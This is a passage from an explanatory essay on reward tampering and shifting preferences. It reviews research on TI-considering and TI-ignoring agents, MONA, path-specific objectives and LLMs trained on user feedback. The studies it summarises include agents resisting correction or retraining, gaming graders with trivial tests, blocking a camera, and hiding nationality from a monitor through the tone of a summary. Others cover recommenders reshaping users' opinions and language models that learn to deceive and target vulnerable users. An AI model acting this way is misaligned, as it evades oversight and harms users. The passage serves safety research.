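The same behavior appears in the paper's gridworld. An optimal TI-considering agent avoids both the user and the parameter tiles and gathers rocks, while an optimal TI-ignoring agent accepts the correction and gathers diamonds.

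The general claims about these designs rest on three assumptions, each of which corresponds to arrows missing from the diagram.

- Assumption 1: the reward function is private, so it does not directly affect the state. If others could inspect it, the agent might change it to convince them that it would cooperate.
- Assumption 2: the reward function is uninformative about transitions. Knowing it doesn't help anyone predict the next state from the current state and action.
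- Assumption 3: the reward function is state-based. When today's function evaluates a future state, the result doesn't depend on which reward function the system will be using by then.

Claim 2 is that, under all three assumptions, a TI-considering agent's only possible instrumental goal for its reward function is to preserve it. Claim 3, which needs only Assumptions 1 and 3, is that a TI-ignoring agent has no instrumental goal to influence its reward function. A TI-ignoring agent plans as if its later actions would not depend on later reward functions, so what those functions might reveal doesn't affect its plans.

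Claim 3 does not guarantee that the agent will receive a correction. Suppose builders obstruct the short route, so that it leaves only five steps of reward. The TI-ignoring agent now takes the detour, which leaves six. It is not trying to avoid the user, but it never receives the correction and keeps delivering rocks. Claim 3 still holds, even though the agent no longer behaves well in the gridworld.

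The choice of learning algorithm may determine which kind of agent designers get. Everitt and colleagues suggest that Q-learning may be naturally TI-ignoring and some variants of Sarsa naturally TI-considering, in line with the results on interruptions.

### Learning the intended reward function

A TI-ignoring agent accepts updates but does not anticipate them. Everitt and colleagues also examine two designs that do. Both are meant to make what the agent learns about its objective independent of its actions.

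A direct learning agent tries to optimise the intended reward function Θᴿ\*. It treats what the user tells it as data Dₜ about Θᴿ\* and updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. In the gridworld, it visits the user as soon as possible if it knows the user's information is trustworthy. If the grid also contained an unreliable source, the agent would not update on information from it.

A counterfactual agent optimizes the reward function that it predicts the user would have given it if it had followed a fixed safe policy, such as walking to the user and staying there. It predicts that this function would reward diamonds, so it gathers them. Stepping on a parameter tile gains it nothing, because doing so doesn't change the function it would have had under the safe policy.

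Neither design removes every reason to influence the user. Under Claim 4, a direct learning agent's only possible instrumental goal for the user's data is to make them more informative about the intended reward function. This claim requires versions of the three assumptions adapted to user data. Under Claim 5, a counterfactual agent's only possible instrumental goal for its implemented reward function is to make it more informative about the counterfactual one. Designers will often welcome such goals, since they lead the agent to find out what people want, but Everitt and colleagues note that an agent could also pursue them by forcefully interrogating the user.

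### When one event changes both the world and the reward

The paper's main diagrams leave out uncertainty about the transition function. Two footnotes give the conditions required for the claims if an analyst adds the hidden transition parameters Θᵀ. For the agents with implemented reward functions, Θᵀ and the reward parameters must have no arrow between them in either direction and no common ancestor. For direct learning, there must be no arrow from Θᵀ to the user's data and none between Θᵀ and the intended reward function.

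The paper does not discuss changing environments, but a small example shows what happens to Claim 2 when one event changes both the environment and the reward function and is therefore their common ancestor.

Suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 for delivering a rock tomorrow. There is a 50 per cent chance that a flood has occurred. After a flood, only the upper path to the goal area is open; otherwise, only the lower path is. The user can see which path is open, but the robot can't. If there has been a flood, the user doubles the reward for rocks because they are then more useful.

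If a TI-considering robot avoids the user, it must guess the path tomorrow and can expect a reward of 0.5. If it visits the user, tomorrow's reward function will reveal whether there was a flood, so the robot will choose the right path and can expect a reward of 1 by today's reward function. Doubling the reward for rocks doesn't change which behaviour is best, so the visit doesn't help preserve the robot's objective. The robot has an incentive to get the update only for the information, so Claim 2 fails.

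Direct learning has the same weakness. The footnote on direct learning mentions only arrows, but a flood that affects both the paths and the user's requests also makes those requests informative about the paths. If the robot can ask the user only one question, it may ask about something that reveals the flood instead of something that reveals what the user wants. This contradicts Claim 4. Claim 5 also depends on Assumption 2 and fails for the same reason.

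Claim 3 still holds. A TI-ignoring robot plans as if it would not see tomorrow's reward function, so it expects 0.5 whether or not it visits the user. It therefore has no reason to seek or avoid the update, though this indifference may cause it to miss useful information.

Such common causes are likely in practice because designers often revise a reward function in response to changes in the world. For example, a company creates one when it changes its recommender's reward ahead of an election. The problem does not arise if the changes follow a timetable the agent already knows, since the agent then learns nothing more about the dynamics from the new reward function. It also does not arise if a hidden regime affects only the transitions.

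Claim 3 does need privacy, which can also fail when others adapt. Suppose publishers learn that a recommender now earns reward for reading time, and start writing longer articles. The reward function then affects which articles are available to the recommender, and through them the outcomes that today's function evaluates. A TI-ignoring recommender could therefore gain by influencing its reward function to influence the publishers.

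The table below applies these arguments to the first five claims. The conclusions and the missing arrows come from the paper, and the verdicts in the last three columns follow from the diagrams. "Outside drift" means a change in the dynamics that has no link to the reward function or the user's data. S stands for states and D for the user's data.

| Claim and agent | Conclusion | Arrows that must be missing | Outside drift | Shared cause | Changing intended task |
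|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Standard | May gain by tampering | None | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| 2. TI-considering | Can only want to preserve the reward function | Θᴿ → S; Θᴿ\* → S; later Θᴿ → today's objective; any link or common ancestor of Θᴿ and Θᵀ | Holds | Fails | Holds, but the agent may resist corrections |
| 3. TI-ignoring | Has no reason to influence the reward function | Θᴿ → S, including by way of Θᵀ; later Θᴿ → today's objective | Holds | Holds | Holds, but the agent does not plan for the change |
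| 4. Direct learning | Can only want D to be more informative about Θᴿ\* | D → S; Θᴿ\* → S; D → reward; any link between Θᵀ and D or Θᴿ\* | Holds | Fails | Holds for the data, but the agent may gain by changing the task |
| 5. Counterfactual | Can only want Θᴿ to be more informative about its counterfactual version | As for Claim 2 | Holds | Fails | Holds, but the agent's estimate can go out of date |

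### A user who changes their mind

Everitt and colleagues say in their conclusion that they focused on learning "a fixed, intended task". Their diagram for direct learning uses a single node, Θᴿ\*, to represent what the user wants throughout the episode. The model therefore assumes that the user's goal stays fixed even when the implemented reward function changes from step to step.

A Bayesian agent that assumes the user's task is fixed adapts slowly when the task changes. Suppose each of the user's messages names the object they want with probability 0.9, and the agent has received ten requests for diamonds when the user begins to want rocks. For this agent, each request for rocks cancels one earlier request for diamonds, so it needs eleven of them before it considers rocks more likely. An agent that expects the user to switch with probability 0.1 between messages needs only one, after which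 it puts the probability that the user wants rocks at about 53 per cent.

The designers have to choose this switching probability themselves. Everitt and colleagues point out that the agent never observes the intended rewards, so it cannot learn from its data how the user's messages relate to them. For the same reason, it cannot learn how often the user's wishes change. If the designers set the probability too low, the agent will treat sincere new requests as errors.

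The paper's remark that a direct learning agent cannot, "by definition", tamper with the intended reward function also depends on the fixed node. If the agent can affect what people want, a path runs from its actions through their later wishes to its reward, and the remark no longer applies.

The counterfactual design depends on stability in a different way. Everitt and colleagues say the agent can learn to estimate the counterfactual reward function if "learnable and stable causal mechanisms" produce it and work the same way in the actual world and under the safe policy. Those mechanisms can change over time, so an agent that learned last year how the user corrects mistakes may predict a correction the user would no longer make.

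It can also fail because of the agent's own actions. Suppose the agent breaks a window, and the user updates the reward function to penalise walking on glass. Under the safe policy, the window would be intact and the user would not have made this update, so the agent may ignore it. The paper acknowledges that a counterfactual agent can ignore real updates like this one. The more the agent's actions change the world, the more often this is likely to happen.

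When the user changes their mind for reasons unrelated to the agent, the design has an advantage over one with a fixed task. The user would also have changed their mind under the safe policy, so the counterfactual reward function changes too, and the agent only has to find out about the change.

Everitt and colleagues suggest combining the designs. The agent would learn the reward function in one of these two ways but ignore any future change to the learning process when planning. If the learning process caused problems, the user could replace it with one that outputs the current implemented reward function, and the agent would have no incentive to resist. This remedies outdated assumptions about the user, but only once somebody notices that they are outdated.

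### Tampering with what the reward function sees

An agent can also feed its reward function false information without changing the function. In a second gridworld, the agent and the reward function receive observations of only four tiles, and the reward depends on how many diamonds appear in the goal area. The agent can visit a tile that adds a fake diamond to its observations, like taping a picture to a camera lens. According to Claim 6, a standard agent may have an instrumental goal to do this.

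One solution is to let the reward depend on the whole history of actions and observations. Claim 7 is that some reward function of this kind avoids the problem if a deterministic policy exists that reliably performs the task. In the gridworld, it would give reward only if the agent steps up, steps right and stops. Everitt and colleagues regard such a narrow function as impractical, and it is even less practical in a changing environment. If the diamond starts somewhere else next month, the function still rewards the old route. A policy that responds to its observations could adapt, but only if the observations reveal the change.

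Bill Hibbard's alternative bases the reward on the agent's beliefs about the state. Fake diamonds then help only if they deceive the agent itself. But the reward function has to interpret those beliefs, and different predictive models may encode them differently. One model might represent 90 per cent confidence that the diamond is in place as (0.9, 0.1), and another as (0.1, 0.9). If the reward equals the first number, it falls from 0.9 to 0.1 when engineers switch models, though nothing in the world has changed.

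According to Claim 8, a TI-considering agent with belief-based rewards may have an instrumental goal to preserve its predictive model. In a stationary environment, this may do little harm once the model is accurate. But if the dynamics drift, the agent has a reason to resist retraining that would correct its outdated predictions. It could also protect its objective by making sure someone adapts the reward function to the new model.

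According to Claim 9, a TI-ignoring agent lacks this goal, so it would let engineers retrain the model. But both claims assume that the implemented reward function is fixed and that the predictive model does not directly affect the environment. Everitt and colleagues argue that the reward function can in principle interpret the agent's beliefs, because an agent that does not tamper with its model keeps a stable relationship between states and beliefs. Retraining can break that relationship even when the agent does not tamper. If the environment drifts, designers must therefore either keep an outdated model or refit the reward function after each update.

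### Restricting the agent to one step

Everitt and colleagues left turning their principles into practical algorithms, and testing them, to later work. One early attempt, *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020), has the agent take one action while asking an overseer to judge another, sampled separately. Even if the action taken corrupts the overseer's answer, that answer is about the other action. The experiments compare this design with agents that ask about the action they are taking, and with one that a neural network penalises for apparent tampering.

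Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, remove a different incentive. MONA stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning reinforces an action if it leads to reward many steps later, which can teach an agent to set up a trick now and exploit it later. A MONA agent instead chooses the action that maximises

rᴵ + rᴬ,

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be in future. The agent can still learn long plans, but only those whose first steps look sensible to the overseer.

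Farquhar and colleagues draw causal influence diagrams for ordinary reinforcement learning and for MONA, and apply the test for instrumental control incentives to each. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action has a path to reward through every later state. Under MONA, the agent has no control incentive on later states and rewards, because they have no path to the quantity it maximises when choosing the current action. It may still have a reason to mislead the overseer within a single step.

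Like other conclusions that rest on the absence of a causal path, this one still holds when the dynamics change, though Farquhar and colleagues do not discuss that case. The conclusion requires that the overseer's approval not depend on what actually happens after the action.

The MONA paper tested the method in three environments. In the first, a language model (Gemini 1.5 Flash) wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. A second model checked whether the tests were correct but not whether they were thorough. After about 500 training steps, the model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning had learned to write the same trivial test ten times. For a sorting problem, it used a list that was already sorted and wrote code that returned the list unchanged. The MONA model wrote code that sorted the list, and it did better overall on separate, thorough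 tests.

In the second environment, the language model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan from the summary alone. Farquhar and colleagues constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the correct label, while comparing income with expenses predicted it 70 per cent of the time. A correct decision earned 1 and an incorrect one −1, so the best possible score without nationality was

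0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

Ordinary reinforcement learning exceeded this score, and the monitor that looked for mentions of nationality almost never flagged anything. The model had learned to signal nationality through the tone of the summary. MONA reached about 0.4.

The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a four-by-four grid in which the agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. An agent that first blocks the camera can push in both boxes and score twice. Agents that optimised over long horizons learned to do this, but the MONA agent did not. When training started from a policy that always blocked the camera, MONA removed that behaviour, which suggests that it changes the incentive rather than only steering exploration away from blocking.

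The requirement on approval mattered in the loan environment. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the decision that an unchanging copy of the model made after reading the summary, the agent learned to write summaries that influenced this copy, and its decisions depended on nationality again.

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, examined how much MONA's results depend on the quality of the approval. In the published data, ordinary reinforcement learning exploited the camera in 91.5 per cent of cases, while MONA never did and behaved as intended in 99.9 per cent. Heath then replaced the perfect approval with approval that a classifier had learned from examples. The best run still showed no exploitation, but it behaved as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time. These were mostly single runs of at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original work.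 Heath also points out that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to exploit the camera.

### Did anything change during the tests?

The MONA experiments used fixed datasets, fixed graders and fixed rules for the grid. Their closest test of a changing world was an evaluation in the loan environment, where Farquhar and colleagues swapped the applicants' nationalities but kept everything else the same, including the correct decision. The score of the model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning fell sharply, but MONA's did not. Since nationality no longer predicted the right answer, a model that relied on it entirely would fall from 1 to −1, while the income rule would still earn 0.4. The evaluation only tested policies after training, so no model had to learn while the data were changing.

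The theorem about MONA does not depend on stationarity, but the agent's usefulness might. The approval in Camera Dropbox came from an optimal policy for that environment, and an overseer with outdated knowledge would give worse advice. Farquhar and colleagues found that agents needed a longer horizon to perform well when noise was added to the approval, and that longer horizons made cheating more likely. If the environment drifts, designers could therefore face pressure to lengthen the horizon, which would bring back the incentive that MONA removes. Nobody has tested this, and outdated advice may not act like random noise.

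Two other studies from 2026 compared separate runs with and without an opportunity to tamper. In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, agents learned a gridworld task with an additional reward that an automated search had designed. All 20 runs solved the task. When the agents had a free reset action that let them tamper with this reward, 4 of 20 runs solved it.

*Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) studies rewards that an agent can fully satisfy, so that further tampering should bring it no benefit. The computed optimal policy tampered once or twice and still reached the goal within 13 steps. Yet the study classed all 80 trained agents as tamperers. In two of its comparisons, 1 of 40 agents solved the task when tampering was possible, compared with 40 of 40 when it was not. An analysis of the optimal policy would have badly underestimated how much these agents tampered, even though their environment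 did not change.

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, come closest to testing a change in the reward function. They implement the idea of judging the future by current values. When an experience brings an unexpected reward, the agent forecasts two policies, one trained with that experience and one without. It scores both by its current estimate of their value, and keeps the experience only if training on it does not lower the score.

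One test is a variant of rocks and diamonds. Each diamond earns 1 per step and each rock −1, but a switch raises the observed reward for rocks to 10. The agent first trains without the switch, then continues learning with it. In another gridworld, a supervisor is always present in the first phase but only half the time in the second. Across the gridworlds and three simulated robot tasks, the method performed about as well as an agent trained on the true reward, while the ordinary learners exploited the flaws.

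These agents therefore coped with a change in their environment. But the change happened only once, between two planned phases, and the first phase was there to teach the agent what to value. In most of the experiments, the agent also scored its forecasts with the true transition dynamics, so the tests do not show how an outdated model would affect the agent's behavior.

The method could also block a legitimate change of task. Opryshko and colleagues prove that if the agent's value estimates are within ε of the true values, it rejects any experience that would lower true performance by more than 2ε. If the user now wants rocks instead of diamonds, a policy that keeps one diamond in the goal area for 50 steps is worth 50 by the agent's old estimate but −50 by the user's new wishes. That error of 100 makes the guarantee useless. If the designers themselves then raised the reward for rocks to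 10, the agent might discard the resulting experience as though it had pressed the switch.

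## Influence on users whose behaviour and preferences change

The repaired recommender earns reward for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts, so changing a user's opinions no longer raises its reward. Everitt and colleagues say this repair works only if the model predicts what the original user would click on, without including the effects of posts the user has already read. They suggest training it to predict how many clicks each post would get if the recommender offered that post on its own. A company can arrange this once, before the recommender goes live, but it is harder to keep doing it as users' tastes change.

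### A frozen click model or a retrained one

Suppose, hypothetically, that 30 per cent of users click on a political post in January, when the company trains its click model. By June, 42 per cent of the recommender's users click on such posts. The rise is due partly to outside drift, in this case an election, and partly to the posts the recommender showed. To separate the two, the company could give a randomly chosen group of users a plain feed in date order. If 35 per cent of this group click on the post in June, outside drift accounts for five percentage points of the rise and the recommender for the other seven.

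| Click model | Predicted click rate in June | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen in January | 30% | Misses the effect of the election |
| Retrained on the recommender's users | 42% | Includes the recommender's own influence |
| Retrained on the group with the plain feed | 35% | Needs users whom the recommender does not affect |

If 33 per cent of users would click on an apolitical post, the frozen model ranks that post and the political one in the wrong order for people's present tastes. If the figure is 38 per cent instead, the model retrained on data from the recommender's users ranks the political post higher only because the recommender has already changed those users.

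Retraining on those users also adds arrows to the time-unrolled diagram:

January posts → opinions → February clicks → March click model → March reward.

If the recommender maximises reward over the whole year, the diagram now contains a directed path from its January decision through opinions to its reward, so the diagram again admits an instrumental control incentive on opinions. A recommender that maximises only the current month's predicted clicks still has no such incentive, provided nothing else in the system optimises across months.

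Freezing the model closes the path completely. The plain-feed group may not close it completely, because its members talk to people who see the recommendations and read articles by publishers who write for the recommender. The company also has to keep the group going as long as tastes keep changing.

### Mistaking one's own influence for outside drift

*Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* (Chandak, Shankar and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of a learner that treats all drift as externally caused. A robot does a daily task by walking, for a reward of 8, or by running, for a reward of 10. Running wears out its motors, which slightly lowers all later rewards for both walking and running. Running still gives a higher reward on any given day, so the learner makes the robot run every day and worsens the damage.

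Suppose each run lowers later rewards by 1 per cent. The running robot earns less than 8 a day from day 24, and from day 48 its total is below that of a robot that always walks. Each day it chooses the better action given the state of its motors, but after a year it has collected about 975, against 2,920 for walking.

Chandak and colleagues want to predict how a new policy will perform using records from an old policy. If the robot has mostly been running, its records show a declining reward for walking, but that decline would stop if the robot walked. Their method, OPEN, corrects for this by giving more weight to days on which the robot acted as the new policy would. If the old policy walks on 20 per cent of days and the new one on 80 per cent, a day of walking gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4. OPEN applies the weights twice, to the day that causes the wear and to the following day, whose reward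 shows the effect. Two days of walking in a row get a weight of 16, which makes the estimates noisy. OPEN uses earlier performance estimates to filter out some of the noise.

The experiments simulated the toy robot, a car whose motor wears out, insulin treatment for diabetes and the dispatch of air ambulances. An estimator that ignored change became more biased as the change got faster. A method designed for outside drift did better, but OPEN usually predicted future performance more accurately, even in the diabetes simulation, where all the drift came from outside. When change was fast, OPEN's estimates sometimes became unreliable too.

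OPEN assumes what Chandak and colleagues call higher-order stationarity, which means that circumstances may change but the way they change must stay fixed. The probabilities for tomorrow's performance, given today's performance and policy, must be the same in March as in October. Users who gradually learn to recognise manipulative posts could violate this assumption. OPEN also measures performance by reward, so if hardening users' opinions brings more clicks, it will correctly forecast high reward for a harmful policy.

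Mey and Oliehoek (2021), in *Environment Shift Games*, want systems to steer such shifts as well as predict them. In their example, a fashion company floods the market with a product that its model predicts will sell, and demand falls as a result. In earlier models, the current regime affects the agent, but the agent cannot affect the regime. Mey and Oliehoek instead represent demand by a shift variable that the company's actions influence. Where they cannot predict the shift, they plan for the worst case by treating nature as an opponent.

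This makes sense for motors and stock levels. But when the shift variable represents users' beliefs, the same knowledge gives a system an incentive to control them. A recommender that models its influence as outside drift may harm users by accident, while one that models its influence correctly can plan to use it. Mey and Oliehoek also warn that the steering is only implicit, so its long-term effects may be hard to control.

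### Hidden incentives and population-based training

Designers might try to prevent such planning by training a recommender only on immediate results. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested whether this works. They use "auto-induced distributional shift" to mean a change in a learner's inputs caused by the learner's own behaviour. A recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks can raise its score by predicting better or by changing its users so that they become easier to predict.

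Machine learning usually assumes that examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). If they are, predictions cannot affect later examples, so a recommender cannot change its audience. Deployed recommenders violate this assumption, but many still behave as if it held, because their training adjusts each prediction by its own error and does not reward making later predictions easier. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive "hidden" if it exists in the environment but the learner would not act on it, even with unlimited capacity and training. An analyst who assumes i.i.d. data has no reason to look for such an incentive, and a new training method can cause the learner to act on it even if the performance measure stays the same.

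Krueger and colleagues devised two deliberately simple tests. In the first, a learner predicts two random numbers that average zero. Predicting zero for both gives the smallest expected squared error at the current step. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first will have no variance at the next step. Such a prediction raises the current expected error by at least 0.25 and lowers the next step's by σ², the variance of the first number. A learner fails the test if it accepts a larger error now to reduce the next one.

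The second test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous action, which it cannot observe.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting gains the agent 0.5 immediately but reduces its reward at the next step by 1. With a discount factor of 0, only the present reward counts, so the agent should defect. Cooperation is a bad sign in this test because it means the agent gives up reward now to improve its future circumstances.

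Ordinary learners almost always passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and makes small changes to settings such as the learning rate. This is a form of meta-learning, in which an outer training loop adjusts how the inner learners learn. With large populations and short intervals, learners often failed, even though each still trained only on its immediate results.

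This happens partly because an outer loop can select learners for benefits that arrive several steps later. When Krueger and colleagues used a different outer algorithm, which maximised reward over the whole interval, learners cooperated only if the interval was longer than one step. But population-based training produced cooperation even with one-step intervals. Krueger and colleagues suggest that it picks up a correlation between cooperating now and having cooperated last time, which puts a learner in the better state. A learner that switches to defecting gains once, but then acts in the worse state it has created, where it scores below those that kept cooperating.

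Q-learning sometimes failed without any outer loop. In 10 of 30 runs with a discount factor of 0, it learned to cooperate most of the time, and this behaviour persisted in longer runs of 50,000 steps. Krueger and colleagues had to choose the starting conditions specially, because otherwise the agent always learned to defect. Because the agent can't observe its previous action, its table averages the rewards from both rows. Most of its data on defection comes from periods of defecting, when the reward is usually −0.5, and most of its data on cooperation comes from periods of cooperating, when the reward is usually 0. The averages can therefore make cooperation appear at least as good as defection, though defection gives a higher reward in either row. The convergence theorem for Q-learning does not cover this case, because the rewards depend on a hidden state that the agent keeps changing.

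Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing a user an article raised that user type's interest in similar articles. Users also became more or less likely to return, depending on how much the top article interested them. The recommender was a small neural network that learned to predict clicks, and the outer loop selected among 20 copies of it by accuracy.

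Over 20 trials, population-based training improved accuracy faster than ordinary training, but it also changed the mix of users faster and their interests faster and further. After a few hundred steps, a single type of user usually dominated the audience. Population-based training caused less change than ordinary training at accuracies below 60 per cent and more above that level. The simulation was built so that some shift would always occur, so it shows that a training method can increase the shift, but not how large the effect would be on a real website. The results also depended on the mix of users changing faster than individual interests.

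Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping, which rotates learners through several copies of the environment so that when a learner improves one copy, the next learner gets the benefit. In the two tests, this reduced failures nearly to the level of ordinary training, although with ten learners and one-step intervals the learners still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time. In the news simulation, context swapping did not noticeably reduce the shift. The copies had developed different audiences, so a learner that suited one copy might not suit the next. A real company would have the same difficulty if it rotated recommenders among groups of users whose tastes had diverged.

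Later work has weakened the case for short-sighted training. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) point out that a shorter horizon rules out some kinds of influence and removes the incentive for others. For example, if influencing a user loses 20 clicks at first and then gains half a click a day, it produces a net gain only after 40 days. But a short horizon can also leave out later harms. Clickbait gains clicks now and loses trust later, so training on only the next click favours it, while a longer horizon can discourage it. Carroll and colleagues say this was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons.

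They also prove a result about long horizons in a simple model where a user has two possible sets of preferences and the change from one to the other is irreversible. If the average reward after the change exceeds the best average without it by a fixed margin, influencing the user is optimal when the horizon is long enough. The proof compares averages over an infinite future in which the rules stay fixed. If the environment changes, the theorem might not apply, because an event such as an election could undo the change in the user's opinions before the recommender had made up the reward it lost by influencing them.

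### What path-specific objectives hold fixed

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, offer a more general way to remove the path through opinions. They divide the state into a robust part S and a delicate part Z. A state is delicate if designers would struggle to write a reward for it and deliberate action could easily harm it, as with a person's political beliefs. The agent then maximises

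U(a, Z_ā),

the return from action a if the delicate state developed as it would have done under a default action ā. When evaluating a, the calculation also assumes some policy for the agent's later actions. It removes every path from the present action to Z, so the agent has no instrumental control incentive on Z.

This allows the user's opinions to change, because the reference user still reads the news, argues with friends and lives through the election. The agent therefore also has no reason to keep the user's opinions fixed, which would itself be a form of control.

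The designer still has to choose the default action, and the definition doesn't determine which one is right. In the three-node recommender, a political post earns 0.4 clicks from a user with mild opinions and 0.9 from one with strong opinions, while an apolitical post earns 0.5 from either. Suppose the default is a plain feed that leaves 10 per cent of users with strong opinions. The political post then earns 0.45 clicks on average, so the agent shows the apolitical one. If the default is last year's recommender, which leaves 40 per cent with strong opinions, the political post earns 0.6 on average, so the agent shows that instead. The agent can't gain by changing opinions in either case, but with the second default it chooses posts to suit opinions that last year's recommender helped to create.

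The reference also starts from the user's actual state at the time of each decision. Farquhar and colleagues remove only the paths from the present action onwards, so the effects of earlier actions remain. If last month's posts happened to harden a user's opinions, this month's calculation starts from the hardened opinions. Measuring from the user's original opinions would avoid this, but over the years that reference would become as outdated as a frozen click model.

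A designer must also work out what would have happened under the default. Farquhar and colleagues note that beyond a single time step, experiments generally cannot identify these path-specific effects, so designers need further assumptions or a model of the user. An outdated user model makes the agent's choices worse but does not give it an incentive to influence opinions. Updating the model with data from users whom the agent has influenced restores the retraining path.

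Even a perfect path-specific objective leaves side effects. Farquhar and colleagues therefore add a third condition, stability, which holds if actions not aimed at the delicate state are unlikely to harm it. They suggest that political beliefs may be relatively stable, because most people can think critically and other influences pull them in many directions. Proving that a system is stable remains an open problem, and stability can change over time. For example, if most people got their news from one recommender, other influences would counteract its side effects less.

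### Which preferences should count?

An agent that serves people over a long period will meet some whose wishes change for good reasons. Carroll and colleagues study this with a dynamic reward MDP. It adds to the ordinary state s a variable θ for the person's "cognitive state", which includes whatever affects how they evaluate the agent's actions, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. The transition function is

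T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ),

so the agent's actions can change θ as well as s.

This transition function has no time index, so preferences can change, but only according to a fixed rule. Adding θ to the state would give an ordinary stationary MDP. Carroll and colleagues object that this would not settle whether a given step should be evaluated with the θ the person has then, an earlier one or a later one. Adding variables to the state can remove nonstationarity without answering this ethical question.

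In the main example, a system can expose a user, Bob, to conspiracy theories. The original Bob would value this at −100. Once he becomes a conspiracy theorist, he values each further exposure at 100. If the objective scores each step by Bob's preferences at the time, converting him increases the total score over any horizon longer than two steps. Ordinary recommender training resembles this objective, since each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment.

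Judging everything by Bob's initial preferences would protect him if he started out opposed to conspiracy theories. But if he already believed in them, the system would keep him believing and draw him back if he began to change his mind. Periodic retraining might not help, because by then Bob might sincerely ask for more of the same.

Serving a person's initial preferences can even give a system an incentive to change that person. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would dislike the life once he became one. A system that serves his initial ambition would push him to become a poet and keep him one, even though he would then rate each step at −10.

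Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, or notions of alignment. They measure the system's influence against an inaction policy, under which the system does nothing, so changes that would have happened anyway, such as the effects of an election, do not count.

| Objective | Which preferences judge the system | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person has at each step | The system may gain by making people easier to satisfy |
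| Final reward | Those the person has at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial reward | Those the person has at the start | The system may lock them in, or change the person in pursuit of them |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had at each step without the system | The system can't help people improve on that course, and may still influence them |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those at each step, but the system must leave the course of preferences unchanged | The system may have to do nothing |
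| Myopic reward | Those at each step, with a horizon of one | Clickbait remains attractive, and the system is less capable |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designers consider correct | Designers must decide what is correct, and influence may still pay |
| ParetoUD | All those the person could come to have | The system may have to do nothing |

Carroll and colleagues call a policy unambiguously desirable (UD) if it is at least as good as inaction under every reachable set of preferences. ParetoUD chooses a UD policy that cannot be improved under one set of preferences without becoming worse under another. It allows a tutor to change a student in ways that the student would welcome both before and after. In Bob's case it permits only inaction, since his two sets of preferences conflict over every exposure.

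The click models from the June example correspond roughly to three of these objectives. The frozen model resembles initial reward and risks locking in January's tastes. Retraining on the recommender's users brings the model closer to real-time reward. The plain-feed group approximates natural shifts, as do path-specific objectives whose default is to do nothing. Choosing between the models therefore also means choosing whose judgement the system should follow.

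More data would not remove the conflict. Carroll and colleagues assume that the designer knows every possible set of preferences and how they change, but the eight objectives still either allow undesirable influence or rule out too much. In practice, designers must also estimate what people would have wanted without the system. This becomes harder the longer the system has been in use, because fewer people remain unaffected by it.

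### Language models trained on user feedback

Carroll and colleagues extend the argument to language models that learn from human ratings. People usually rate a response after reading it, so the standard method resembles final reward. A model can then get a better rating by persuading the reader through flattery, an authoritative tone or the omission of awkward facts.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They used reinforcement learning to train language models on approval from simulated users, in settings including therapy-like conversations and help with bookings. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users when this brought approval. Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with the others.

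Such targeting is hard to detect. An auditor who read conversations with 100 randomly chosen users would have a 13 per cent chance of seeing no vulnerable users. The average persuadability of users is also a poor guide to the incentive, because a small vulnerable group can be enough to create it. Williams and colleagues tried continued safety training and used other language models to filter out bad responses. These measures helped in some settings but backfired in others, sometimes producing subtler manipulation. Because the users were simulated, the results show what this kind of training can teach a model, but not how often real users would reward that behaviour.

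A commercial model showed a milder version of the problem in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that made the model excessively agreeable. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025) that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting this behaviour. Because OpenAI made several changes at once, the episode does not isolate the effect of user feedback.

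Experiments with people suggest that agreeable responses can change users and still earn good ratings. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 language models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than other people did. In two experiments with a total of 1,604 participants, those who received sycophantic advice about a personal conflict became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the advice more highly and were more willing to use the model again. The researchers did not train a model on these ratings, but a company that did would be learning from people its model had already influenced, as the recommender's company does when it retrains its click model on its own users.

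## When the causal links themselves change

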